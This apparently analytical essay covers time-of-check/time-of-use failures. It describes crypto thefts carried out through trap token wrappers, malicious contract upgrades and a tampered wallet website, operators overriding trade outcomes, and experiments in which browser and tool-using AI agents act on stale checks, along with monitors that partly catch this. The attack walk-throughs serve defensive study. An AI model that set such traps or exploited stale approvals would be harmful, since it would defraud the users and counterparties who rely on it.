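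Zheng and colleagues' safety test fits this failure better than the binding test. The bot approved the contract it meant to, for the intended token and amount, so the binding arguably had not changed. But the approval was safe only if the wrapper used it up immediately, and the wrapper no longer did.

CertiK and BlockSec describe the early trades as building trust, but that may overstate what those trades did, because the bot's decision rules are not public. According to BlockSec's dates, the bot made its first trade one block after the attacker started setting up the trap, so it needed no track record before granting a small allowance. The published evidence doesn't show whether the day of normal trading led the bot to accept larger amounts or only gave the attacker time to see how it behaved.

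### Why a good record was weak evidence

Even if the bot had carefully recorded every trade, the record would have told it little about the danger it faced. Suppose that 1 in 100 unfamiliar wrappers belongs to a thief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds after a run of good trades:

P(thief | good trades) / P(honest | good trades) = [P(thief) / P(honest)] × [P(good trades | thief) / P(good trades | honest)].

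An honest wrapper will almost always handle a small trade properly, and so will a thief's wrapper if the thief is waiting for a larger sum. The last fraction is then close to 1, and after 40 good trades the odds are still about 1 to 99. The record helps to rule out a broken wrapper or a thief who steals at the first opportunity, but it can't rule out a thief who waits.

A good record was also cheap to produce. The two early trades for which CertiK and Blockaid give figures each earned the bot about $2. At that rate, 423 profitable trades would have cost the attacker less than $1,000, for a return of $7.5 million. The early trades were a poor guide to the later ones because the stakes were so different. The largest allowances were about 13,000 times the size of the smallest, and a thief who wouldn't bother to steal $13 may well steal $160,000.

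A record of past trades would be better evidence about the next one if nobody could change the contract or anything it relied on, because the same rules would apply to them all. It would also be better evidence if the counterparty stood to lose more by cheating than it could gain. The fake wrappers had been trading for less than a day, and their owner was anonymous. Refusing every newcomer would mean giving up trades that a rival would take, but the bot could have kept trading with newcomers and checked afterwards what they had done with its permission.

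### The missing test

CertiK and BlockSec both say the bot should have checked after each trade that none of the allowance remained, and cancelled any remainder. The attacker could not have faked the result, because each token's own contract records its allowances, and the attacker did not control the real WETH, USDC or USDT contracts. BlockSec adds that an unused allowance after an apparently successful trade is a strong sign of a malicious token. The bot could therefore have stopped dealing with that wrapper after one bad trade, and perhaps with all 66, since they had identical code.

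This test also leaves a gap if the bot runs it in a separate transaction, because the attacker could use the allowance first. The actual attacker let allowances build up for somewhere between 19 minutes and an hour, so even a slow cancellation would probably have saved most of the money. But an attacker who knew that the bot cancelled leftover allowances would have taken the money sooner. To prevent that, the bot would have to test and cancel within the trade's own transaction. A later section covers this and caps on allowances.

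Blockaid instead recommends that trading firms apply a policy before signing that blocks approvals to contracts it has flagged as malicious, or to any contract outside an approved list, and that they monitor the wider market for suspicious contracts. It sells a product for each, Cosigner and Onchain Monitoring, and says Cosigner would have stopped the bot before the first lasting allowance. A strict approved list would have done so, but it would also have kept the bot from trading most new tokens. The flags alone would have worked only if Blockaid had raised them early enough. Blockaid says it raised them during the attack, before the final transaction, but gives no time. The lasting allowances all date from about the last hour, so a flag raised in the final minutes would have come too late for most of them.

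## What happened when code was replaced long after it had been approved?

In June 2026, the attacker changed the fake wrappers' behaviour in the same block as the bot's trades. Other thieves have replaced code days or longer after people checked it, and one replaced a proposal that voters had already approved.

### The Tornado Cash vote

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that runs a blockchain project by voting, usually with one vote per token. Its members often vote on a contract whose code will run if the proposal passes. In May 2023, members of Tornado Cash's DAO approved a proposal to penalise participants accused of cheating. According to *Explained*, Behnke's (2023) account for the security company Halborn, the proposal supposedly used the same logic as an earlier, legitimate one, but it also included a function for deleting the contract.

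After the vote, the attacker deleted the contract and put different code at the same address, a method that Ethereum blocked the following March. The governance system then ran the new code, which gave 10,000 votes each to a set of addresses the attacker controlled. Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* puts the total at 1.2 million new votes, enough to outvote the roughly 700,000 legitimate ones and control every later decision.

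The voters could have found the deletion function by comparing the published code with the earlier proposal. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) point out that nothing guarantees that a proposal's description matches its code. The security researcher Sam Sun, quoted in *Be Careful What You Vote For* (DSHR's Blog, 2023), warned that even published code can mislead voters if the contract can delete itself.

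Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance* reports a warning sign in the week before the attack, when someone created many addresses and used them to lock zero tokens in the voting system. Observers dismissed this as a failed attack, but those addresses later received the new votes.

So voters could have learned that someone was able to replace the code, though not what the replacement would do. Only a careful reader would have noticed, and in the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, voters used only about 5% of tokens in an average vote. CertiK's co-founder Ronghui Gu told Fortune (2023) that proposals need outside audits, but that the industry had no such practice. Auditing every proposal would be expensive and would slow down voting.

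Few other DAO proposals seem to have carried this risk. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) examined about 120,000 contracts that DAO proposals called. More than 99% had published source code, and the study found none that a developer could delete and replace in this way.

False descriptions are a separate problem from replaced code. *Mind the Gap: Detecting Description-Execution Mismatch Attacks in DAO Governance* (2026), which shares only its main title with Lilienthal and Hong's paper, identifies 69 malicious proposals, nine of them previously unreported. One, at Fei DAO, was described as a routine asset swap but would have given an attacker the power to upgrade a contract. The attack did not require changing the code after the vote, so simulating the proposal beforehand could have exposed it.

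Estimates of the Tornado Cash loss range from about $655,000 to $2.2 million. DSHR's Blog quotes 360 ETH ($655,300), and Rekt gives 430 ETH (about $750,000). Six days after the attack, Fortune reported that the attacker had sold about 470,000 of the DAO's tokens and laundered 572 ETH, and put the loss at over $1 million. These figures probably count the proceeds at successive dates. Behnke values 483,000 stolen tokens at $2,173,500, or $4.50 each. The attacker probably received much less, because selling so many tokens drove the price down.

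The attacker later proposed returning control to the members. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against.

Most of the money deposited in Tornado Cash was never at risk from the takeover. Rekt reports that about $275 million was in pools the attacker could not drain, and Blockworks explains that the pools' code was immutable. Nova, a smaller version on another blockchain, held about 500 ETH and could be upgraded by vote. A seven-day timelock on upgrades gave its users time to withdraw.

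### Three thefts through admin keys

The other common way to replace approved code is to use the admin key. Munchables, a project on the Blast blockchain, hired four developers who were probably the same person. Halborn says this developer built the project as a proxy and kept the power to upgrade it from a personal address. The developer used that power to record a false balance of 1 million ETH, then upgraded the contract to a secure version, which left the false balance in the proxy's stored data.

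The developer waited until users had deposited enough money, then withdrew about $62.5 million in March 2024. Munchables recovered $60.5 million after the blockchain investigator ZachXBT linked the four identities and the developer handed over the necessary keys.

An audit of the final code could have found it sound, though the auditor could still have reported that the developer controlled upgrades and might have found the impossible balance in the stored data. Users had no notice of the withdrawal, and a timelock on upgrades would not have given them any, because by then the developer didn't need another upgrade to make it.

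In April 2025 an attacker took 18.4 million tokens, worth about $70 million, from the payment platform UPCX. Halborn thinks the attacker probably stole a private key, used it to make a malicious upgrade, and then withdrew the tokens from several of the project's management accounts. Halborn describes no waiting period between the upgrade and the withdrawals. An audit could have identified the address that was able to make upgrades, but not predicted that someone would steal its key. Halborn recommends requiring several keys, so that stealing one is not enough.

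Humanity Protocol, an identity-verification project, required three of six keys for upgrades on Ethereum and three of five on Binance Smart Chain. But The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* reports that one computer held backups of seven of the project's keys, including three from each group.

On 8 June 2026 an attacker used the stolen keys to replace the code of the project's bridge, a contract that moves tokens between blockchains, and took about 141 million H tokens. The attacker also took control of the token contract on Binance Smart Chain and created new tokens. Zealynx's *The bytecode you audited is not the bytecode that runs* (2026) says the new code went live as soon as the contract accepted the signatures. Someone who had read the token's code the day before would have found no function for creating tokens this way.

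Quantstamp's *Investigation Summary* (2026), which Humanity commissioned, traces the theft to a phishing email that a director opened on 5 June. By 7 June the attacker could control the director's computer remotely. The attacker spent about eight hours selling tokens, and the price fell by about 89%.

The number of new tokens is still in dispute. Quantstamp gives about 100 million, Humanity's own report gives 300 million, and Rekt's *Humanity Protocol* cites an outside count of about 1.5 billion. The usual loss estimate is $36 million. Quantstamp had traced more than $21 million in ether by 11 June and was still counting the proceeds on the other chain.

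Rekt's claim that no audit would have caught this is true of the malware and the backups, because an auditor would have seen separate keys on the blockchain, not that one computer held copies of them. But an auditor could have seen that upgrades had no delay. Zealynx, which sells audits, says it rates this as a high-severity problem when a single transaction can make the change.

### The wallet website that Bybit relied on

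Some approvals depend on software outside the blockchain. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit stored ether in a contract that required at least three people to approve a transfer. They prepared and approved transfers through Safe{Wallet}, an outside supplier's website. On 21 February 2025, attackers used an altered version of that website to steal about $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

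According to findings by Safe and the security firm Mandiant, reported in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the attackers broke into a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February and used the developer's access to reach the company's cloud systems. A file on the website was replaced at 15:29 UTC on 19 February, according to a forensic report quoted by Richardson (2025) in The Daily Hodl.

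The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) cites an interim report by the security firm Sygnia, which found that the malicious code in the altered file activated only for Bybit's contract and one other, probably the attackers' own. Other customers could have tested the website during those two days and found it working normally.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that on 21 February Bybit's signers approved a change to a wallet's code that looked to them like a routine transfer between two of the exchange's wallets. The wallet was a proxy, and its new code let the attackers take the money. Two minutes after the malicious transaction, the attackers put a clean file back on the website.

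The Safe Ecosystem Foundation said that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in Safe's contracts or source code, and Bybit (2025) said that investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. Both statements can be true because the attackers changed the file that Safe's cloud storage sent to the signers. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), written on the day of the theft, suggested that the attackers had hacked the signers' devices, but later investigations did not support that.

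The website showed the signers one transaction and asked them to sign another, so their last check was wrong from the start. Their trust in the website had already been out of date for two days. An audit of Safe's source code would not have helped unless someone also compared that code with the file the signers' browsers loaded. Rivas and colleagues say that restricting the browser to known versions of the file could have stopped the attack, provided the attackers couldn't also change the page that loaded it.

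The signers' wallets received the altered request, so the evidence was available before they approved it. But the request was hard for a person to read, and Bybit had approved a legitimate request of a similar form in January. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service could have compared each transaction with fixed rules. An automated signer could do the same, but someone would first have to specify what a routine transfer is allowed to do.

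### What 37 upgrade incidents had in common

Wang and colleagues searched four public databases of blockchain security incidents and found 37 from 2017 to 2024 that involved upgradeable contracts. These incidents involved more than $400 million in total. Wang and colleagues looked for borrowed code in the attack transactions, then read the victims' contracts to find the cause. They describe eight types of upgrade risk in four groups. One of the eight, a clash between function labels, had caused no known incident.

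| Group | Incidents | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Faulty setup | 4 | Parity, 2017: an attacker took ownership of a logic contract that nobody had set up properly and destroyed it, locking up $155 million |
| Conflicts between versions or contracts | 7 | EFVault, 2023: new code misread an old deposit limit as part of a price calculation, and the service lost about $5.1 million |
| Flawed new logic | 12 | Ankr, 2022: an upgrade removed the restriction on who could create tokens, leading to a loss of about $5 million |
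| Malicious code | 14 | Radiant, 2024: an attacker with several stolen keys upgraded a lending pool and took about $58 million |

Malicious code was the largest group, with losses of $115 million, but the other three groups account for 23 of the 37 incidents. The categories are not always clear, though. Wang and colleagues consider Ankr suspicious because someone exploited the change immediately after the upgrade. The $400 million total seems to include about $110 million that an upgrade at the lending service Aave froze for a week.

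Wang and colleagues attribute two of the 14 malicious incidents to dishonest owners, two to votes and one to an upgrade function that anyone could call. Stolen keys explain nearly all of the other nine. The two thefts by owners took about $32 million, almost all of it from Meerkat Finance, and account for a larger share of the money than of the incidents.

In June 2023 an attacker took over Atlantis Loans, which its developers had abandoned, by voting through a malicious upgrade. According to a Protos account quoted in the comments on DSHR's Blog, the new code used old allowances to take about $1 million directly from past users' wallets. Those allowances were granted to the contract's address, so they remained valid after its code changed. Some victims may already have withdrawn their deposits and no longer thought of themselves as customers.

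The collection is probably incomplete. Wang and colleagues warn that they may have missed small thefts, and their method covers only upgrades that use borrowed code, which excludes Tornado Cash. Munchables is also missing, perhaps because its final withdrawal used a sound version of the code.

Wang and colleagues also searched their much larger collection of upgraded contracts for similar problems and found 31,407. Most of these are not very alarming, because 19,619 were proxies that left the standard field for an admin's address empty. They think this often happens because developers use the contract's general owner for upgrades instead. An agent has more reason to care about the 3,065 upgrades that added code allowing a privileged account to move assets out of the contract. Some of that code may have a legitimate purpose, but an agent that had checked only the previous version would not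 know it was there.

### Audits cover one version

An audit or a vote covers only the version that was presented for review. But people identify a contract by its address, a token by its name and a website by its web address, all of which can stay the same when the code changes. Tornado Cash members approved one version of a proposal, and the governance system ran another from the same address. Humanity's users held a token with the same name and address after its rules had changed.

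An agent can make the same mistake by recording that an address is "audited" and trusting it indefinitely. To avoid this, it would need to record which version the auditors read and compare that with the code now in use. Even this check would not have revealed the false balance at Munchables, which was in the stored data, not the code.

Audits can still be informative about future changes if they report who can replace the code and how much notice users will get. Zealynx argues that an audit should cover the people with the upgrade power as well as the contract, but not all audits do. Feichtinger and colleagues studied 28 incidents at DAOs and found that only nine involved flaws in the code or a connected system. More involved control of voting tokens, yet almost all the critical problems that auditors had reported were code flaws. The study had only a small sample of such reports, so this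 is weak evidence about audits in general.

### Dishonest owners and stolen keys

A malicious upgrade can look the same on the blockchain whether the owner made it or a thief did using the owner's keys. The clearest example is the Humanity Protocol incident, which ZachXBT first suggested was staged. After tracing the stolen money, he concluded that the theft of the keys was separate from the suspicious trading he had noticed. Rekt reports that the security company PeckShield still called it a staged theft. Hakan Ünal of the security firm Cyvers said the transactions could look similar either way, because the person making them would have valid admin rights.

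The evidence for stolen keys seems stronger because Quantstamp examined the director's computer and found malware. But Humanity paid for that investigation, and Quantstamp says it may update its findings.

Munchables doesn't fit neatly into either description because the project seems to have been honest but gave the upgrade power to a dishonest developer. An agent that checked only the project's reputation would not have assessed the developer who could replace the code.

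The difference between a dishonest owner and an honest one whose keys are stolen matters more before an agent deals with a contract than after it has lost its money, when the difference may affect only the chance of getting the money back. A dishonest owner's good record is weak evidence, as it was with the fake wrappers. An honest owner's record is better evidence of good intentions, but it doesn't show how well the owner protects the keys. To judge that, an agent would need to know how many people must approve an upgrade and whether they store their keys separately. The blockchain shows how many keys a contract requires, but not who has copies of them.

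If a thief uses stolen keys to announce an upgrade, a timelock's delay may give the honest owner time to cancel it, unless the thief has also taken the power to cancel. If the owner is the thief, users can protect themselves only by withdrawing their money and cancelling their allowances before the delay ends.

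## What if the operator changes the terms or the outcome and leaves the code alone?

The thefts described so far depended on replaced code, altered data or a hidden switch. The people who run a trading venue can often change a result without any of these, because they decide which markets stay open, which price counts and sometimes whether a completed trade stands. An agent could be wrong about all three even after checking all of the venue's code.

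### The JELLY settlement

Hyperliquid is a blockchain-based exchange for perpetuals, which are bets on a token's price with no end date. Traders who are long win money from traders who are short when the price rises, and lose money to them when it falls. Hyperliquid's validators publish the prices used to value these bets. If a trader's losses grow too large, the exchange closes the bet, and a shared pool of money called the HLP vault may have to take it over.

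On 26 March 2025 a trader used this backstop to shift a losing position onto the vault. According to Blockworks' *A memecoin short squeeze pushed Hyperliquid to the brink*, the trader opened an $8 million short on JELLYJELLY, a little-traded joke token, and then drove up the token's price. The short failed, the vault inherited it, and the price kept rising. Blockworks puts the vault's paper loss at over $10 million at its peak. FXStreet's *Hyperliquid escapes liquidity crisis following JELLYJELLY short squeeze, delists token* (2025) gives a potential loss of $12 million and a paper profit for the trader of $8.2 million, presumably on other positions that gained from the rise.

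The validators then voted to delist the token and closed every open position at $0.0095, the price at which one of the trader's accounts had opened its short. The market's closing price was $0.037555, nearly four times as high, according to The Defiant's *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols*. The vault made a profit of $703,000 at the lower price. FXStreet reports that its position covered 392 million tokens, so it would have lost about $10.3 million at the closing price.

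Traders who were long bore the cost. Suppose an agent had gone long at $0.02. It would have been up 88% at the closing price, but the settlement would have left it down by more than half without the agent doing anything. Hyperliquid later announced that its foundation would refund traders who had been long as if their positions had settled at the closing price. That would restore the agent's gain, but only because the foundation chose to pay.

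Hyperliquid's team defended the delisting by citing "evidence of suspicious market activity". The vault was a communal pool, and settling at a price the trader had pushed up would have rewarded the manipulation. Critics objected that a supposedly decentralised exchange had overridden its own market, and that the vault had profited while other users lost. Closing the market seems easier to defend than the settlement price the validators chose, which turned the vault's loss into a profit. The refund amounts to an admission that this was unfair to the traders on the other side.

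Hyperliquid has since moved delisting decisions to votes on the blockchain, with each validator's vote weighted by the tokens staked with it. AMBCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that a delisting takes effect automatically once enough votes support it, and that users should expect validators to announce their intentions beforehand. An agent may get some warning, but the validators can still close a market while the agent has money in it.

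### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Singapore's courts have ruled on a similar decision by an exchange to cancel trades between automated programs (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020). Quoine ran the exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that based its offers on the other offers there. If the program found too few, it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin (BTC) for 1 ether so that it could keep running. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 BTC.

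Quoine's own trading program supplied most of the offers on the exchange. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update that program, so the program stopped placing new offers for ether. Over the next six days the remaining offers ran low. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price.

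B2C2 received about 3,092 BTC for 309 ether, which had been worth about 12 BTC at the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back. By then B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of it on nine other exchanges. The program relied on completed trades being final, and Quoine reversed them after the program had acted on that assumption.

### What Quoine's terms allowed

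Under Quoine's terms, filling an order was "irreversible". Quoine argued that this bound only its users, but both courts that heard the case disagreed. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court reasoned that firms trading on many exchanges at once need to know that a completed trade will stand, because uncertainty on one exchange can upset their position on all the others. In return, each trader has to guard against the risks of its own program.

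Quoine also relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website four weeks before the trades. One sentence said that Quoine might cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value". Quoine's terms allowed the company to change them "with or without providing notice", so it argued that posting the statement had been enough to add a new term.

Both courts held that users still needed some way to learn that the terms had changed and how. The Court of Appeal based this partly on Quoine's own terms, which treated anyone who kept using the exchange after a change as having accepted it. That makes little sense if the user could not have known about the change. Quoine had put the statement behind a separate link, presented it as a summary of risks, and posted no notice telling users that their terms had changed.

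This gives users limited protection, because neither court required Quoine to get their consent. The trial judge thought the natural way to change the terms would have been to email users, or to post the new terms with a notice pointing out the change. He also considered the "aberrant value" sentence clear enough to enforce if Quoine had added it properly, and had seen evidence of similar clauses on other platforms. The Court of Appeal read the sentence more narrowly and held that it would not have covered these trades anyway. A better-drafted clause, properly announced, could probably have given Quoine the power it wanted. An agent that finds the word "irreversible" in a venue's terms should therefore look for exceptions and for a clause on changing the terms.

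### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 saw the trades until the next morning, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

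The judges looked at what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew, because B2C2's program was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so its offers followed from choices he had made. The majority in the Court of Appeal asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such mistakes. They considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, so a programmer who discovers a mistake and leaves the program running to exploit it is not protected by his earlier ignorance.

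Boonen had thought trades at that price unlikely. He had set the price mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 in abnormal conditions, and had twice lowered it. The majority found nothing sinister in this and rejected the defence. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the trades.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. B2C2's own reaction seemed to him to settle the matter, since it had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it had immediately recognised as the result of an error. The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen thought after the trades.

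The judges disagreed about what people accept when they let programs trade for them. The majority thought both sides had chosen a method that gave nobody a last look at a trade, and that a court should not add one afterwards. Mance did not think that using a computer meant accepting the results of an obvious malfunction. The majority's rule suits an agent whose main risk is that a venue will undo its trades, though an agent that had just made an absurd trade itself would be better off under Mance's.

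The majority's rule would not necessarily protect someone who sets a trap. The maker of the fake wrappers that emptied jaredfromsubway designed them so that only a mistaken bot would deal with them, which is the kind of knowledge the court looked for in Boonen. The rule is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because its developer may not know what it will offer on a given day. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

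B2C2 won, but the Court of Appeal ruled almost three years after the trades, and the amount of compensation was still undecided. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that doing so would cause Quoine substantial hardship. The Court of Appeal also held that Quoine did not hold customers' coins on trust, and compared an account balance to a bank deposit, which is a debt. If Quoine had gone bankrupt, B2C2 would probably have had to claim alongside Quoine's other creditors.

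### One-sided changes in contract law

The best-known US ruling on terms posted without notice concerns a telephone contract. Talk America took over Joe Douglas's long-distance service from AOL, added charges and an arbitration requirement, and posted the revised contract on its website. *Amending Terms of Service* (2007), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says Douglas went four years without learning of the new terms. In July 2007 a federal appeals court held that they did not bind him and, according to Stanford CIS (2007), noted that no federal appeals court had considered the question before.

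The court reasoned that a revised contract is only an offer until the other side accepts it, and that customers have "no obligation to check the terms on a periodic basis". In a footnote quoted by Out-Law News, it added that Douglas would have had to look every day and compare every word with his existing contract. That would be a burden for a person but not for a program, so a company might argue that an agent's owner had a fair chance to notice the change. The argument may well fail, because the need for acceptance does not depend on how hard it is to check, but the 2007 ruling does not settle the question.

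The ruling left other gaps. FindLaw's *The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit Rightly Holds* (2007) calls it unfortunate that the court did not discuss what kind of notice is adequate. Internet Cases' *New provisions in online terms of service of no effect without notice* points out that customers might be able to waive their right to notice. Quoine's terms came close to such a waiver, but the Singapore courts interpreted them as still requiring notice and so did not have to decide whether a clearer waiver would have worked.

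The European Union's Directive 93/13/EEC, from 1993, goes further for consumers, who are not bound by unfair terms they did not negotiate. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes one that lets a business change the contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. A business may still reserve the right to change an open-ended contract if it must give reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. The directive also relaxes the rule for products whose price follows a financial market that the seller does not control. That exception would be a poor fit for a venue that picks its own settlement price. The directive covers only people acting outside their trade or profession, so it might help someone whose agent does the household shopping, but not a firm like B2C2.

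Unlike these rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting was written for automated agents. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with an official guide. It is a template, with no legal force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another template, meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the Model Law and other recent UN texts.

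Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it, because its terms are in computer code, or because they include information that keeps changing, such as a market price. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an agent's action is attributed to the person who uses the agent for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. An owner therefore cannot deny responsibility for a purchase just because the agent relied on an old price.

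Article 8, which countries may leave out, stops the other party from relying on an agent's action, but only if the agent's owner could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. The parties can agree to exclude this rule, and the guide says that the article allows for trading platforms' own rules on reversing mistaken trades.

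The result could be uncertain in a case like the puzzle contract. An owner who cuts the reward after seeing an answer surely knows that the solver expected the full sum, so the second condition seems to hold. The first is harder to meet, because the contract's public code showed that the owner could cut the reward at any time. A court might decide that the solver should have expected a cut. The Model Law also contains no rule on when one party may change the terms, and leaves that to each country's existing law. It doesn't specify how to establish what a party using an automated system knew or intended, which is the question that divided the judges in Singapore. UNCITRAL considered including a rule on this but left it to the courts.

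### Known and anonymous counterparties

B2C2 could sue because it knew who had taken the bitcoin, had a written contract with them, and had agreed that Singapore's courts would hear any dispute. It also had enough money at stake to justify years of litigation, unlike an agent's owner who loses a few hundred dollars. To make such a claim, an owner needs to show which terms applied when the agent acted, so a dated copy is worth keeping. Signed price and purchase terms, which a later section covers, would be stronger evidence.

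The JELLY settlement would have been harder to challenge. A trader who received no refund would first have had to establish whether the foundation, the validators or anyone else owed them a contractual duty, and then whether the exchange's rules allowed the settlement.

A good legal argument may be almost useless against an anonymous thief. The maker of the fake wrappers left no name, no written terms and no agreed court. Courts can sometimes follow stolen or misdirected coins to someone they can identify. The Singapore Court of Appeal cites a 2018 Canadian case in which a company called Copytrack sent ether to an investor by mistake. The Canadian court let Copytrack trace and recover the coins after they had passed to other people, but Copytrack knew from the start whom it had paid.

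## Do AI agents act on stale checks?

In published experiments, AI agents often act on stale checks. Jiang and colleagues gave ten browser agents a limit of $600 for a ticket, and all ten went ahead after the price rose to $700 while they were deciding. Some newer models check again before acting, but a model may do so in one task and not in another. The DeFi losses in earlier sections were real, whereas nearly all the evidence about AI agents comes from tests in which researchers arranged the change. These tests show what agents do when something changes between the check and the action, but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

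### Plans that rely on an earlier look

Lilienthal and Hong published the first study of this failure in AI agents in August 2025. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated bank, travel, office and Slack accounts. An agent completes these tasks through tool calls, which are requests to run a program, such as one that reads a calendar or sends a payment. Lilienthal and Hong removed the tasks about planted instructions and those that need only one tool call, leaving 66.

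They then read the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand. They labelled a task as open to the failure if an early call read something and a later call depended on it staying the same. For example, an agent might look up a free hour in a calendar and then book a meeting in it. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks this way. They named the collection TOCTOU-Bench and used it to test three defences on an agent running GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that is weak by current standards.

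One defence rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check something and rely on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong think the effect was small because the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools. Rewording also can't help much when the task requires the agent to read something before acting on it.

Another defence was a monitor that stopped the agent when it was about to complete a risky pair of tool calls. GPT-4o used the tool descriptions to label each ordered pair of tools as risky or safe. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable cases when it examined the correct sequences, but only 14% with the agent's own plans. Detection was weak because the monitor had only the tool descriptions, while the human labellers also considered the request and the plan. For example, reading a calendar and then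 sending an email is risky only if the email depends on the calendar, but the tool descriptions are the same either way.

The monitor seems to have raised very few false alarms. Lilienthal and Hong report that it scored 0.57 on the agent's plans, where guessing would score 0.5. For a yes-or-no detector, that score is the average of the share of vulnerable plans it catches and the share of safe plans it leaves alone. If the monitor caught 14% of the vulnerable plans and scored 0.57, it must have left nearly all the safe plans alone.

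The third defence joined two linked tool calls into one operation, so that the model did no reasoning between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. But the model can't read the first result before the second call runs, so joining calls suits only decisions that can follow a fixed rule written in advance.

With all three defences in place, the share of completed runs containing the vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% probably counts only the cases the monitor detected, since 55 of the 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable. 14% of the 56 vulnerable tasks is about 8, which is 12% of 66. If the 12% does count only detected cases, most of the vulnerable runs remained vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong also counted plans that could be exploited, not actual exploits.

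### Web pages that change while an agent decides

Jiang and colleagues tested agents on web pages that change during the task. They built DynWeb, a set of nine pages that change on a fixed schedule, and added five real sites that change on their own. They ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases.

The cases cover three kinds of change. In a layout change, something moves or appears, such as a subscription pop-up that covers the link the agent was about to click. In a data change, a price, bid or stock count changes but the page looks much the same. In an expiry, a one-time code or a visual puzzle stops being valid before the agent submits it.

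The ticket purchase is an example of a data change. The user tells the agent to buy if the price is $600 or less. The agent sees a price of $500, so buying is the right decision. While the model is deciding, the price on the page changes to $700. The agent then clicks the purchase button, which has neither moved nor changed, and the next page doesn't show the new price. In the earlier notation, the action a is "buy at the current price", Bind(a, s_c) is $500 and Bind(a, s_u) is $700.

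Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) avoided all five layout failures but failed in the nine cases that involved data or expiry.

Those three agents read the page's structure and choose an element, such as the button with a given label. If the button moves, the browser still finds it, and if the button disappears, the action usually fails harmlessly. Many of the other agents work from a screenshot and click at a position, so the click lands on whatever is there by then. The difference is like that between a Unix file descriptor, which stays attached to one file, and a path name, which can come to refer to a different file. One agent, Midscene, reads the page's structure but still clicks by position, and it failed the layout cases too.

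Keeping track of the right button doesn't help with the ticket, because the agent's decision depended on the price it had read, and nothing tied the click to that price. Similarly, an agent can find the correct box for a code and enter one that has expired.

The result is strong evidence that these agents had no protection against a change during planning, but weaker evidence about harm, because Jiang and colleagues timed the changes on their own pages to happen then. Some of the real-site tests were also strict. In one, the agent had to report Apple's share price from Yahoo Finance, which updates every few seconds, and a slightly old answer counted as a failure. Few users would mind that, though it might matter if the agent were about to place an order.

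### Checking the page just before acting

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI. While the model plans, a monitor in the browser records changes to the page's elements, text and layout, ignoring cosmetic ones such as a new background colour. Just before the agent acts, the system checks the record and, if it contains any changes, cancels the action and alerts the user.

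They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. Every case failed without the check, and none failed with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Telling the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

A cancelled action counts as a success in this test, so the 0% failure rate doesn't mean the agent finished its tasks. Many sites change constantly for harmless reasons, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements can cause unnecessary pauses. Zheng and colleagues' rule against acting on any changed record had the same drawback. The monitor also detects only changes that reach the page. If a seller raised the price on its own server without updating the display, the monitor would record no change and the purchase would go ahead.

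Some gap remains even for visible changes, because the browser can't check the page and click in a single step. Jiang and colleagues measured this remaining gap at about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning before. They also worked out how likely a hostile page would be to hit it. Suppose the agent's planning time is equally likely to be anything from a to b seconds, the remaining gap lasts w seconds, and the page has to choose the moment of its change in advance. The highest chance of success is then

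w / (b − a).

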